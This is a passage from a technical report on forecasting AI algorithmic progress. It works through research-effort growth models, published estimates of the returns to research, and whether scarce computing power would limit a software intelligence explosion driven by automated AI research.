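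In the field where effort had tripled every year, the same tenfold rise over a decade is a severe slowdown. The old trend would have multiplied effort 59,000 times, so a tenfold rise leaves it at about one six-thousandth of its trend level. With λ = 1, the pace of progress falls to 56% of its old value within the first year, even though effort grows by 26% that year. Over the whole decade, the tenfold rise adds about one trend-year to what flat effort would have produced. Using the 2.9-fold growth rate from the worked example on measuring effort barely changes the result. With λ = 1, total progress over the decade is 3.5 trend-years instead of 3.4 (own arithmetic).

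The effect of λ also reverses between the two fields. A higher λ, meaning less duplication, raises projected progress when effort grows faster than before and lowers it when effort grows more slowly. With a higher λ, more of past progress came from growth in effort, so slower growth reduces progress more. A forecaster who lowers λ to be cautious will get a more cautious projection for the slow field but a more optimistic one for AI.

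The timing of the rise matters less than it did when β was zero. Suppose effort at AI companies keeps tripling every year until it reaches ten times its starting level, which takes just over two years, and then stays flat. Progress over the decade is then 4.2 trend-years with λ = 1 and 5.1 with λ = 0.5, compared with 3.4 and 4.4 for the smooth rise (own arithmetic). Half or nearly half of that progress comes in the first two years.

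### A sudden tenfold step above trend

Now suppose that effort jumps to ten times its trend level on the first day and then keeps growing at its old rate.

The pace of progress immediately rises by a factor of 10^λ. But faster progress uses up the easier improvements sooner, so difficulty rises faster than effort. The pace falls until the two are in balance again, which happens at the old rate of one trend-year per year because effort is still growing at its old rate.

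The total gain is easy to calculate. In balanced growth, as Jones shows, A is proportional to R^r. Ten times the effort therefore leaves A, in the long run, 10^r times as high as it would otherwise have been. At its old growth rate of r·g₀, A would have needed ln(10^r)/(r·g₀) years to rise that much. The returns to research cancel again, leaving

total gain = ln(10)/g₀ trend-years

A one-time tenfold rise in research effort adds, in total, as many years of progress at the old rate as effort would have taken to rise tenfold on its old trend. The gain is about 2.1 years if effort had tripled every year, and about 58 years if it had grown by 4% a year. The duplication parameter affects how quickly the gain arrives but not its total size. All figures in the table are this report's own calculations.

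| Earlier growth of effort | λ | Pace just after the step | Pace after one year | Pace after ten years | Trend-years gained after ten years | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% a year | 1 | 10 | 7.4 | 2.5 | 34.5 | 58 |
| 4% a year | 0.5 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 16.5 | 58 |
| Tripled every year | 1 | 10 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Tripled every year | 0.5 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

Jones gives a formula for the half-life of such a burst, the time until the growth rate has fallen halfway back to its long-run value. If effort had been tripling every year before a tenfold step, the half-life is about one month with λ = 1 and six months with λ = 0.5. If effort had been growing by 4% a year, the half-life is 2.4 years with λ = 1 and 14 years with λ = 0.5 (own arithmetic). In Jones's example, a growth rate that jumps from 1% to 2% a year takes 14 years to fall halfway back if β is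 3, a typical value for the whole economy, and about two centuries if β is 0.2, his value for computer chips.

A half-life of one month is unrealistic because the equation assumes that new effort affects progress at once. In practice, new staff need time to learn the work, and experiments take time to run. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* acknowledges that better models arrive some time after the computing power does, at least because they take time to train. In a real laboratory, the burst of progress would probably be lower and longer than in the table. The total gain would be the same, as long as the delay does not change how much research eventually gets done.

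### Common errors

In these examples, ten times the effort produces ten times the pace only if no effort is duplicated, and only at the moment of a sudden increase. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models how AI companies might behave under an agreement to restrain development. In its model, quadrupling research computing power only doubles the pace, and this holds only at a given level of capability.

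Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, make a similar calculation for a larger increase. They imagine AI systems that replace each researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. In their simple model, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast, and the faster thinking multiplies that by a further 5.5, making progress 15 times as fast overall. Extra speed helps more than extra copies because a faster researcher does not duplicate her own work. Progress also rises less than labour because computing power for experiments is fixed. The 15-fold increase is only an initial speed-up, and they model separately whether progress then accelerates or slows.

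A projection can also go wrong by leaving out the baseline. With the same λ and the same path of effort, ten times the effort gives 23.5 trend-years in one field and 3.4 in another. The trend-years here also count only algorithmic efficiency, although growth in training computation improves AI systems too. Davidson and Houlden assume that each source has lately contributed half of overall progress, so they count six years of software progress as three years of AI progress. On the same assumption, the 3.4 trend-years in the table would be worth 1.7 years of overall progress, to which any growth in training computation would add (own arithmetic).

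Growth rates cause a subtler problem, because the equation uses continuous rates while most people quote annual ones. The difference is negligible at 4% but large at higher rates. It affects MacAskill and Moorhouse's path for fitting a century of progress into a decade, in which effort jumps suddenly and then grows 40% a year. With their λ and past growth of 4%, the trend-years formula gives 89 years for that path instead of 100, because they compound the 40% once a year, which multiplies effort by 29 over ten years. The 40% is a continuous rate, so effort should multiply by 55. With this correction, the path does deliver a full century, and effort rises nearly 1,200-fold in total rather than some 600-fold. A tenfold rise spread over the decade would deliver about 20 years of progress (own arithmetic).

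The most consequential mistake in long-range forecasts is to treat a temporary rise in pace as a lasting one. Suppose an AI company whose effort has been tripling every year suddenly acquires ten times the effort, and progress runs at three times its old pace for a few weeks. Observers who extrapolate that pace will predict 30 trend-years of progress for the decade. With λ = 0.5, the formula gives 12, of which ten would have happened without the extra effort (own arithmetic). Economists call the lasting gain a level effect and a permanently faster pace a growth effect. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) finds the same division in a fuller model that includes investment in physical capital. In that model, more research changes the economy's long-run level and can have large effects during the transition, but it doesn't change the long-run growth rate.

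Level effects can still be very important. In Jones's accounting, they produced more than 80% of American growth in income per person since the 1950s, through rising education, a growing share of people in research and a better use of talent. A gain of 58 trend-years would transform any field, even if the pace eventually returned to normal. A second gain of the same size would require a second tenfold rise.

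### If the past was not balanced growth

The trend-years formula uses past growth in effort to work out how fast difficulty is rising. If effort sped up or slowed down shortly before the decade began, the pace of progress will not have caught up yet, and g₀ gives the wrong answer. The remedy is to use the present growth rate of algorithmic efficiency directly. In the formula, β·g_A takes the place of λ·g₀, where g_A is the growth rate at the start of the decade:

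years at the present pace = ln(1 + β·g_A·∫R^λ dt) / (β·g_A)

β no longer cancels. Suppose effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling every year and λ is 1. With β = 1, the past was balanced growth, and a tenfold rise in effort over the decade yields 3.4 years of progress at the present pace, as before. The same rise yields 5.7 years with β = 0.5 and 2.0 years with β = 2 (own arithmetic). The forecaster therefore needs a separate estimate of β, which is among the hardest quantities in the model to measure.

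The direction of the error is easier to judge than its size. The growth rate of A rises whenever λ·g_R is greater than β·g_A. If research effort has recently started growing faster, progress should still be accelerating towards its new steady rate, so the original formula will overestimate how fast difficulty is rising and underestimate progress. If growth in effort has recently slowed, the formula will overestimate progress.

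The evidence on balanced growth in AI is mixed. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* finds that OpenAI's computing power for research and training and the length of tasks its models could complete both grew at roughly constant rates from 2018 to 2025, as they would under balanced growth. But the growth of computing power sold worldwide has slowed since 2023, while AI systems have begun to add research effort not captured by counts of staff or chips. These two changes push the error in opposite directions.

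Fast growth makes the assumption safer. When effort triples every year, the pace of progress adjusts to a change within months, so a few years of steady growth bring a field close to balance. At 4% a year, the adjustment can take decades. The assumption is therefore safer for AI's 3.4 and 4.4 trend-years than for the slower field's 23.5 and 15.9, because a change in research effort a generation ago could still be affecting the slower field's pace today.

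## Estimating the returns to research effort

The trend-years formula depends on the duplication parameter, λ, and on how fast effort grew in the past. To estimate how much extra effort raises algorithmic efficiency, A, a forecaster also needs the returns to research, r. If a laboratory keeps its effort at ten times the old trend, A eventually reaches 10^r times the level it would otherwise have reached. Published estimates of r for software include 0.83 and 1.89, which imply multiples of about 7 and 78 (own arithmetic).

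Most central estimates of the returns to research effort in AI lie between 1 and 2. Their uncertainty intervals are wide, and most include 1, the value above which AI systems doing research might make progress self-sustaining. Estimates of λ are scarcer and less reliable.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

In balanced growth, r equals g_A/g_R, so the simplest way to estimate it is to measure both growth rates and divide. Erdil and colleagues call this the naive method and consider it good enough for a rough calculation. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI, assuming that A and R both triple every year, which gives an r of 1. If effort instead grows 2.9-fold a year, as in the worked example, r is 1.03 (own arithmetic).

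The same division can't determine λ. If effort and algorithmic efficiency both double every year, so that r is 1, then λ and β could both be 1 or both be 0.5. If both are 1, the extra effort doubles the pace each year and the extra difficulty halves it. If both are 0.5, the two effects are weaker but still cancel, so the historical record looks the same. Progress would differ between the two cases only if effort departed from its trend. If effort suddenly quadrupled, the pace of progress would quadruple with λ = 1 but only double with λ = 0.5.

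More years of data on steady growth do little to help estimate λ and β separately. In American data for 1948 to 2014, the number of researchers and the level of productivity rose almost in step, with a correlation of 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that, for separating λ from β, these 67 yearly observations are about as informative as three would be if the two series were uncorrelated.

### The whole economy and computer chips

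The best-known use of the method is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020). The economists looked for fields where they could measure both the output of ideas and the research behind it. They dropped many because they could not measure the research. Lighting, for example, has an excellent price record, but light became cheaper through research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they saw no way to add up all the relevant work.

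For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues measured ideas by total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. They measured effort by dividing investment in intellectual property by the earnings of college-educated men, which turns dollars into an approximate number of researchers. Productivity grew by 1.4% a year and effort by 5.2%, a ratio of 0.27. Their own, slightly different method gives 0.32 if λ is 1. At 0.32, each doubling of productivity takes nearly nine times the research effort of the one before (own arithmetic).

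The ratio is much higher for computer chips, another of the paper's cases. Research effort on chips rose 18-fold, or roughly 7% a year, while the number of transistors grew 35% a year, which makes r about 5 (own calculation).

The value of r depends on the unit of progress, so the gap between 0.32 and 5 does not mean that chip research is 15 times as productive as other research. If engineers counted the transistors along one edge of a chip instead of all of them, progress would be half as fast in the new unit and r would be 2.5. Forecasters therefore can't use r from the economy or from chips as an estimate for AI. They can more safely use λ from other fields, because changing the unit of A changes β but not λ.

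Erdil and colleagues fitted the full equation to the same economic data, allowing for random variation from year to year. They estimated r at 0.25, close to the original estimate. But they estimated λ at 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82, so they could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that research effort has no effect on productivity. Anyone who relies on the figure of 0.32 therefore needs some other reason to believe that this measure of effort drives productivity. Research may still raise productivity, since a poor measure of effort could produce the same result.

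### What is known about λ

Economists usually estimate λ by regressing patents or productivity growth on research spending or the number of researchers, while holding the existing stock of ideas constant. Sequeira and Neves pooled many such estimates in a 2020 meta-analysis and, according to Erdil and colleagues, found fairly strong diminishing returns to extra effort, which implies a λ well below 1. Bad data may explain some of this result. If a change in patent law alters the number of patents but not the amount of research, a study that uses patents to measure effort will find that effort hardly matters.

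A sudden change in effort would be more informative. One of the largest came in the Second World War, when the US Office of Scientific Research and Development paid companies and universities to do applied research. In *America, Jump-Started* (2023), Gross and Sampat found that the places and technologies that received this money were still producing more patents in the 1970s. This shows that a burst of research can have lasting effects, but it does not isolate λ, because companies and researchers gathered in the favoured places after the war and effort there stayed high.

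The best data on λ for software come from computer chess. Stockfish is a free chess program whose developers test every proposed change on a shared network of computers. Erdil and colleagues took 255 measurements of its playing strength between 2013 and 2024. They converted each gain into the computing power it would save at equal strength. A gain of 100 points on the Elo scale, the standard rating for chess players, equals about a doubling of efficiency (own arithmetic). They measured research effort by the number of tests completed each day. Testing did not rise in step with efficiency, so they could estimate the parameters separately. They found λ = 0.39, β = 0.48 and r = 0.83, with standard errors of 0.08, 0.07 and 0.15.

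The naive method of dividing one growth rate by the other would have given an r of 2.4, nearly three times as high, because Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by only 23%. If r is really 0.83, testing that grows by 23% a year can sustain progress of only about 19% a year (own arithmetic). Stockfish was therefore improving much faster than it could have continued to, and the naive method gave too high an r because it assumes the pace is permanent. AI could also be improving faster than growth in research effort can sustain, which would make the naive estimate of r too high there as well.

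The chess result has weaknesses too. Effort is measured in tests rather than people, and people may duplicate one another's work more or less than tests do. Volunteers may also contribute more when the program is improving quickly, in which case progress partly drives effort. Erdil and colleagues looked for a way to correct for this but did not find one.

For AI, the uncertainty about λ has little effect on the tenfold calculation. If effort rises tenfold over a decade in a field where it had tripled every year, the formula gives 4.8 trend-years with the chess value of 0.39 and 3.1 with the economy-wide value of 1.33. The choice of λ matters more in a field where effort had grown by 4% a year, where the results are 14 and 28 trend-years. It also matters in the first days after a sudden tenfold increase, when the pace would rise 2.5-fold with the lower λ and 21-fold with the higher one (own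 arithmetic).

### Estimates of r for software and AI

For most kinds of software, the only information on progress is an average rate over a decade or so. For four such fields, Erdil and colleagues combined one published rate of improvement with the number of authors who had published on the subject. A single data point can't determine the equation, so they started with a very broad range of possible values, in which r had a 90% chance of lying between 0.03 and 37, and updated it on the evidence. For computer vision, where efficiency doubled every nine months from 2012 to 2022, the 90% interval for r narrowed to between 0.8 and 2.4. The estimates of λ remained too uncertain to use, with a 90% interval of 0.3 to 6 for computer vision.

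In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared the doubling times of AI software with the growth in the number of researchers. For language models, they started from estimates that training efficiency doubles about every eight months and that the cost of running a model halves about every four. The eight-month figure omits improvements that developers make after the main training run, and the four-month figure includes cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. They settled on a doubling time of six months, which is a fourfold gain each year. Their estimates of r range from 1 to 4.

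Davidson and Houlden use a median r of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Their r covers only labour, the thinking part of research, and holds computing power for experiments fixed, so it is lower than an r for all inputs together. If labour had the one-third weight of the worked example, an r of 3 for all inputs would become 1 for labour alone (this report's arithmetic). They also adjusted the evidence to account for AI systems becoming smarter over time. Their range reflects judgement as well as data, and they acknowledge that guesswork significantly affects the results.

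In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill estimate the returns to research effort at 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision. They also warn that the data and assumptions behind the debate are less reliable than most people realise.

Tadepalli divides a growth rate of 0.92 for efficiency by a growth rate of 0.86 for staff at the leading laboratories, which gives 1.07. Unlike the other estimates, his mainly concerns the computation needed to run a model rather than train it, because the computation needed to run AI researchers determines how many of them a given number of chips can support. The 0.92 is a weighted average of four published rates. Half the weight is on the rate at which the price of answering graduate-level science questions with freely available models fell, after subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware. The price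 data cover only April 2024 to November 2025, while the staff figures begin in late 2022.

| Source | Field | Method | r | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues | US economy | Growth rates, λ = 1 | 0.32 | none |
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | Full equation, 255 data points | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | One data point and a broad prior | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
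| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | Same | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Logic solvers | Same | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | Same | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Forethought | AI software | Doubling times and researcher numbers | none | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software, labour only | Adjusted growth rates and judgement | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
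| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Estimate from past progress | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | Estimate from past progress | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Running AI models | Growth rates | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Training AI models | Growth rates | 1 | none |

These estimates are not fully independent, because several use the same studies of language models and computer vision, and nearly all assume balanced growth. Erdil and colleagues had enough data to check that assumption in two cases. Dividing the growth rates gave nearly the same r as fitting the full equation for the US economy, but a far too high r for chess software.

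Choosing whose effort to count can change r more than any statistical refinement. Tadepalli notes that research and engineering staff across the whole AI sector have grown by about 23% a year. Dividing his 0.92 by that slower growth would raise r from 1.07 to 4.4. Ho and Whitfill's measure, which counts experiments as well as staff and gives computing power a weight of two-thirds, grows at a rate of 1.15 and would lower r to 0.8 (own arithmetic). A forecaster who applies the sector-wide 4.4 to the rapid growth of one laboratory will greatly overestimate progress.

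### How fast algorithms have improved

The numerator of the ratio is just as uncertain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates, from 231 models released between 2012 and 2023, that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, notes that two other estimates are close to this one. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was rising about fourfold a year, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a rise of about threefold a year from the prices of freely available models. The agreement is partly a coincidence, since the first estimate is about training, the second is an executive's guess and the third is about the cost of running models.

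Estimates diverge further when they cover more of the work of developing a model. Early studies counted only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Estimates limited to this stage omit the large gains developers have since made in later stages, for example by training models to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists an analysis that found reasoning training to be as big an improvement as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, on at least some benchmarks.

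The table shows the value of r that each rate would imply if effort grew 2.9-fold a year, as in the worked example. These values of r are this report's own calculations.

| Yearly rise in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining, small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining, the largest models | 0.9 |
| 2.7-fold | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 0.9 |
| 3.5-fold | All software, from the length of tasks AI can do | 1.2 |
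| 4-fold | Training and running language models | 1.3 |
| 10-fold | All software | 2.2 |

The tenfold rate comes from *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 Epoch AI newsletter by Anson Ho. The 3.5-fold rate comes from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Its 95% interval, about 2-fold to 37-fold (own arithmetic), is wider than the range of rates in the table. More recent data should help, but since 2024 companies have published little about the computation used to train their models.

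A large error in the estimated cumulative gain produces a much smaller error in r. The 2024 study put the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold. One critic argues that larger models also tended to use newer methods, and that correcting for this could make the total ten times smaller. Spread over 11 years, that correction would lower the yearly rate from 2.5-fold to 2-fold, and r from about 0.9 to 0.7 (own arithmetic).

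### Computing power as a confounder

Dividing growth rates to estimate r assumes that research effort produced all the growth in algorithmic efficiency. But the computing power used to train notable models also grew roughly fourfold a year over the same period. If some of the measured gain came from bigger training runs rather than from better ideas, the estimate of r is too high.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain to particular inventions. They trained small transformers, each time replacing one modern component with an older equivalent, and measured how much more computation the model needed. Most components improved efficiency less than twofold. All the changes together, including the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, the leading earlier design, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying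 the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. The total stayed below 100-fold even with further inventions that other researchers had measured.

The researchers then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating this trend to the largest training runs of 2023 makes the early transformer 352 times as efficient as the LSTM. Around 2022, laboratories also began to divide computing power better between model size and training data, which adds another 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that the study could explain.

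*Algorithmic progress in language models* credited the transformer with only a sevenfold gain, about a fifth of the total on a logarithmic scale. In the later study its share is 72% (own arithmetic). The later figure depends on a very long extrapolation, because the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and commercial language models have many thousands of times as many. The finding that the advantage grows with scale is more secure than the figure of 352.

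Increasing scale can inflate estimates of r. Suppose a new design's advantage over the old one doubles with every tenfold increase in computing power. If training runs grow fourfold a year, measured algorithmic efficiency rises by about 50% a year even without any further innovation (own arithmetic). The measured rate also depends on the baseline. Progress appears to continue every year if a transformer is compared with an LSTM, but there is none if it is compared with another transformer.

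Removing the part of the gain that depends on scale greatly lowers r. Tadepalli quotes a larger total gain from the same research, 6,930-fold, of which a factor of 2,700 depends on scale. That leaves a 2.6-fold gain over 11 years, or about 9% a year. With his figure for staff growth, r would be 0.1 instead of 1.07 (this report's calculation). He gives this rate only a sixth of the weight in his average.

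Davidson had raised a similar concern in an online discussion, writing that researchers may have been "plucking low-hanging fruit for each new scale of hardware". Each increase in computing power let them try methods that nobody could have tested before, and these opportunities would stop appearing if computing power stopped growing. He lowered his estimate of r for that reason.

Cunningham and colleagues accept that past gains favoured large training runs, but they offer another explanation. Laboratories knew that their computing power would keep growing, so they looked for methods that would work well at the next scale and had little reason to look for ones that make the most of a small training run. If computing power stopped growing, researchers would turn to methods for small runs, as university laboratories with few chips already have to some extent. If this explanation is right, the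 small gains at small scale result from what researchers chose to work on and are weak evidence of how much there was to find.

Some evidence supports this reply. The 700-fold gain in matching GPT-2, a small model by today's standards, amounts to about 2.5-fold a year, well above the 1.5-fold rate that Gundlach and colleagues' results imply for small models. The switch from the LSTM contributed nothing to this gain, because GPT-2 was already a transformer. But the gain is for one model, judged only by its accuracy at predicting text, and does not show that researchers could have reached the abilities of today's best models without much larger training runs.

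How much this dispute matters depends on the projection. If computing power for training keeps growing as it has, the historical r already includes its effect, and a forecaster can use that r without knowing how much of it came from scale. If research effort rises while training runs stay the same size, as in scenarios where AI systems take over research on a fixed stock of chips, the historical r is probably too high, and nobody knows by how much.

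### Experiments that would separate the causes

Research effort and computing power rose together, so historical data can't separate their effects. Cunningham and colleagues propose that laboratories give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power for experiments. If a team with twice as much of both makes progress 31% faster, λ is 0.39, as in chess; if it makes progress 68% faster, λ is 0.75. Doubling only the staff would give a lower estimate, because it would also reflect the shortage of computing power.

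To separate the effect of better ideas from that of bigger training runs, a laboratory could limit some teams to training runs of a fixed size for a year, let other teams' runs grow at the usual rate, and then test every team's methods at several scales. If the limited teams improved efficiency at their own scale about as fast as the others did at theirs, the reply from Cunningham and colleagues would be right and the historical r would hold on fixed hardware. If the limited teams soon ran out of improvements, that would mean past progress had depended on growing computing power.

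Such experiments tie up skilled people and scarce chips. Cunningham and colleagues mention two less demanding options. Laboratories could run the experiments with AI systems in place of human staff, though AI systems may duplicate one another's work more or less than people do. Laboratories could also ask research managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing power or twice of both. The answers would be opinions, but from people who regularly decide how to allocate staff and computing power.

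A long enough experiment could also measure β. With effort held constant, a team that has doubled efficiency should see its percentage rate of improvement fall by 50% if β is 1 and by 29% if β is 0.5 (own arithmetic).

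## Allowing for scarce computing power and work that cannot run in parallel

The calculations so far apply one multiplier to all research effort. But AI systems that do research could multiply labour a thousandfold while a laboratory's stock of chips grows only a few-fold a year, leaving researchers with far more ideas than they can test. In the usual formula for combining two inputs, ten times the labour with the same chips raises research effort only two- to threefold. A thousand times the labour raises it from twofold to more than thirtyfold, depending on how well labour can replace computing power.

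### When only labour grows

Economists often combine two inputs with the constant-elasticity formula:

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is research effort (R in the earlier calculations), K is computing power for experiments, L is the labour of people and AI systems, and ρ is the substitution parameter. Y, K and L all start at 1, so a Y of 2 means that effort has doubled. The two weights of ½ make labour and computing power equally important at the start.

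If ρ is 1, the formula is a plain average, and labour can fully replace computing power. As ρ approaches zero, the formula becomes √(KL). Each doubling of labour then adds 41% to effort, however much labour there already is. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, leaving only the term for computing power. Effort can therefore never exceed 2^(−1/ρ) times K. The table shows this report's own calculations with K fixed at 1.

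| ρ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10.4 | 32 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 10 | 31.6 | none |

With ten times the labour, the highest result is less than twice the lowest, so the choice of ρ from the table doesn't change the conclusion much. With a thousand times the labour, the highest is 16 times the lowest, and the choice largely determines the forecast.

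Measured in trend-years, a multiplier on labour alone adds less than the same multiplier on all research effort. In a field where effort had tripled every year, permanently raising all research effort to ten times its trend level adds 2.1 trend-years. If only labour rises tenfold, and labour and computing power then both keep tripling every year, the gain is 0.5 trend-years at ρ = −1 and 1.0 at ρ = 0. Raising labour a thousandfold adds 0.6 and 3.1 trend-years at the same values of ρ (own arithmetic).

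The result also depends on weighting the inputs equally. If a laboratory spends its money well, each weight is that input's initial share of the research budget, and computing power's share was two-thirds in the worked example on measuring effort. With that weight, the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 falls from 32 to 7.6, and a thousand times the labour yields 4.2 times the effort instead of 10.4 (own arithmetic).

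More chips raise the ceiling on effort in proportion. If labour rises a thousandfold over a decade and computing power tenfold, effort rises 39-fold at ρ = −0.4 and 100-fold at ρ = 0 (own arithmetic). The formula gives effort, and the pace of progress can rise by less. If λ is 0.5, the 2.4-fold rise in effort from ten times the labour makes progress 1.6 times as fast (own arithmetic).

### An attempt to measure substitution

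Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how easily labour replaces computing power at four laboratories. Their small sample of fewer than 30 yearly observations covers DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. They assume that each laboratory buys the mix of staff and chips that does its research most cheaply. A laboratory should therefore shift towards chips when wages rise relative to the price of computing power, and they can estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ, from the size of the shift. σ is the percentage by which the ratio of chips to staff rises when staff become 1% more expensive relative to chips. It equals 1/(1−ρ), so a σ above 1 means a positive ρ and no ceiling.

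Using total research computing power as the input, they estimated σ at 2.58, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.6. At that value, multiplying labour by 1,000 without adding chips would multiply research effort by about 330 (own calculation).

They then replaced computing power with the number of experiments a laboratory could run at the scale of its largest models, and the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, labour can't replace experiments at all, so a thousand times the labour would add nothing.

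The two results conflict because computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, while a large experiment became more expensive relative to wages because the largest training runs grew so fast. Over the same period, laboratories spent a growing share of their budgets on computing power. When buyers spend a larger share on something as it gets cheaper, they are using it to replace something else, but when they do so as its price rises, they probably can't replace it.

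Data problems affect both estimates. Whitfill and Wu pieced together many of the wages from job postings and salary websites, and they had to guess which chips each company used in each year. A more basic flaw in the second estimate is that it assumes a fixed ratio of research to training computing power, so the number of large experiments never changes in the data. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the result badly wrong. The assumption also pushes the estimate towards zero, because the regression controls for the same training computing power that is used to calculate its outcome, which leaves little variation for prices to explain.

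The first estimate uses better data, but adding the size of training runs as a control should not have changed the result if total computing power were the right input. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

### Arguments about the strength of the bottleneck

Forecasters lack a good measurement of ρ from AI research, so they borrow values from other industries or reason about how researchers would use extra labour. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson reports that economic estimates of ρ range from about −1.2 to −0.15. With equal weights, these values imply a ceiling of roughly 2 to 100.

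In a passage that Davidson quotes, Epoch AI used as an example Oberfield and Raval's estimate of σ for American manufacturing, which was 0.7, equivalent to a ρ of about −0.4. It concluded that a bottleneck this strong would end any acceleration driven by software alone before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson was unsure how Epoch AI reached that figure. His reconstruction is that progress could never exceed about six times its present pace, and that diminishing returns would then slow it.

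The general concern does not depend on the manufacturing figure. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns that models with labour as the only input overstate the case for runaway progress if experiments matter and better software does not greatly reduce the computing power they need. Scarce chips can seriously limit progress even at ρ = 0, where there is no ceiling. Ho and Whitfill give computing power a weight of two-thirds and find that this cuts the effective returns to research to about a third, which puts them below 1. Some inventions are also useful mainly at large scale, which Epoch AI counts as a further bottleneck.

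Davidson expects ρ to lie between −0.2 and 0 for AI research. He gives little weight to the manufacturing estimates, partly because they typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold. Using them to predict the effect of a thousandfold change means extrapolating very far. They also describe the effect of adding workers rather than making workers smarter or faster, and research depends heavily on ability.

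Estimates of ρ also depend on how much time there is to adjust, and long-run estimates are closer to zero. A factory that suddenly gets twice as many workers can't use them all well in the first year, but over decades its managers can redesign production around them. Davidson suggests that AI researchers who think quickly could reorganise their work within days or weeks. They could also choose the routes to progress that need the fewest chips, such as designing better experiments, stopping unpromising ones early or building better tools around existing models.

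In his most direct argument, he asks how much faster algorithms would improve if a laboratory suddenly had unlimited numbers of extremely capable researchers but no new chips. From his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers, he finds a limit below ten times the present pace implausible and a limit below 30 times somewhat implausible. With equal weights, this makes values of ρ below about −0.3 implausible and values below about −0.2 somewhat implausible.

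This argument gives a value for ρ only by assuming an answer to the disputed question, and Davidson accepts that a sceptic could believe in a low ceiling. The resulting ρ also depends on the weights. If computing power has a weight of two-thirds, a ceiling of at least 30 requires a ρ above −0.12 (own arithmetic). Forecasters who disagree about ρ should therefore compare the ceilings they assume, since the same ρ can imply very different ceilings under different weights.

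Davidson concludes that scarce chips would do little to slow progress until labour had grown by several orders of magnitude, because the results for ρ = −0.2 and ρ = 0 stay fairly close until then. They are close when labour grows tenfold, but they differ by a factor of three when it grows a thousandfold. If labour grew a hundred-thousandfold, effort would rise 20-fold with ρ = −0.2 and 316-fold with ρ = 0 (own arithmetic).

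### Whether the limit is chips or large experiments

The formula treats labour and computing power alike, which causes a problem for anyone who believes in a strong bottleneck. If a laboratory with fixed chips soon stops benefiting from extra labour, one with fixed staff should soon stop benefiting from extra chips. At ρ = −0.4, no amount of computing power could raise the research effort of a fixed staff more than 5.7-fold.

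The history of AI seems inconsistent with ρ = −0.4. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a blog post by Greenblatt and Lifland written mainly by Ryan Greenblatt, puts the computing power available for AI research at more than ten million times its level when AlexNet, an image-recognition model, appeared in 2012. The research workforce grew far less, yet laboratories still want more chips. At ρ = −0.4, a hundredfold rise in chips per researcher should cut computing power's share of a well-spent budget from 50% to 14% (own arithmetic). In Whitfill and Wu's data, the share going to wages fell instead.

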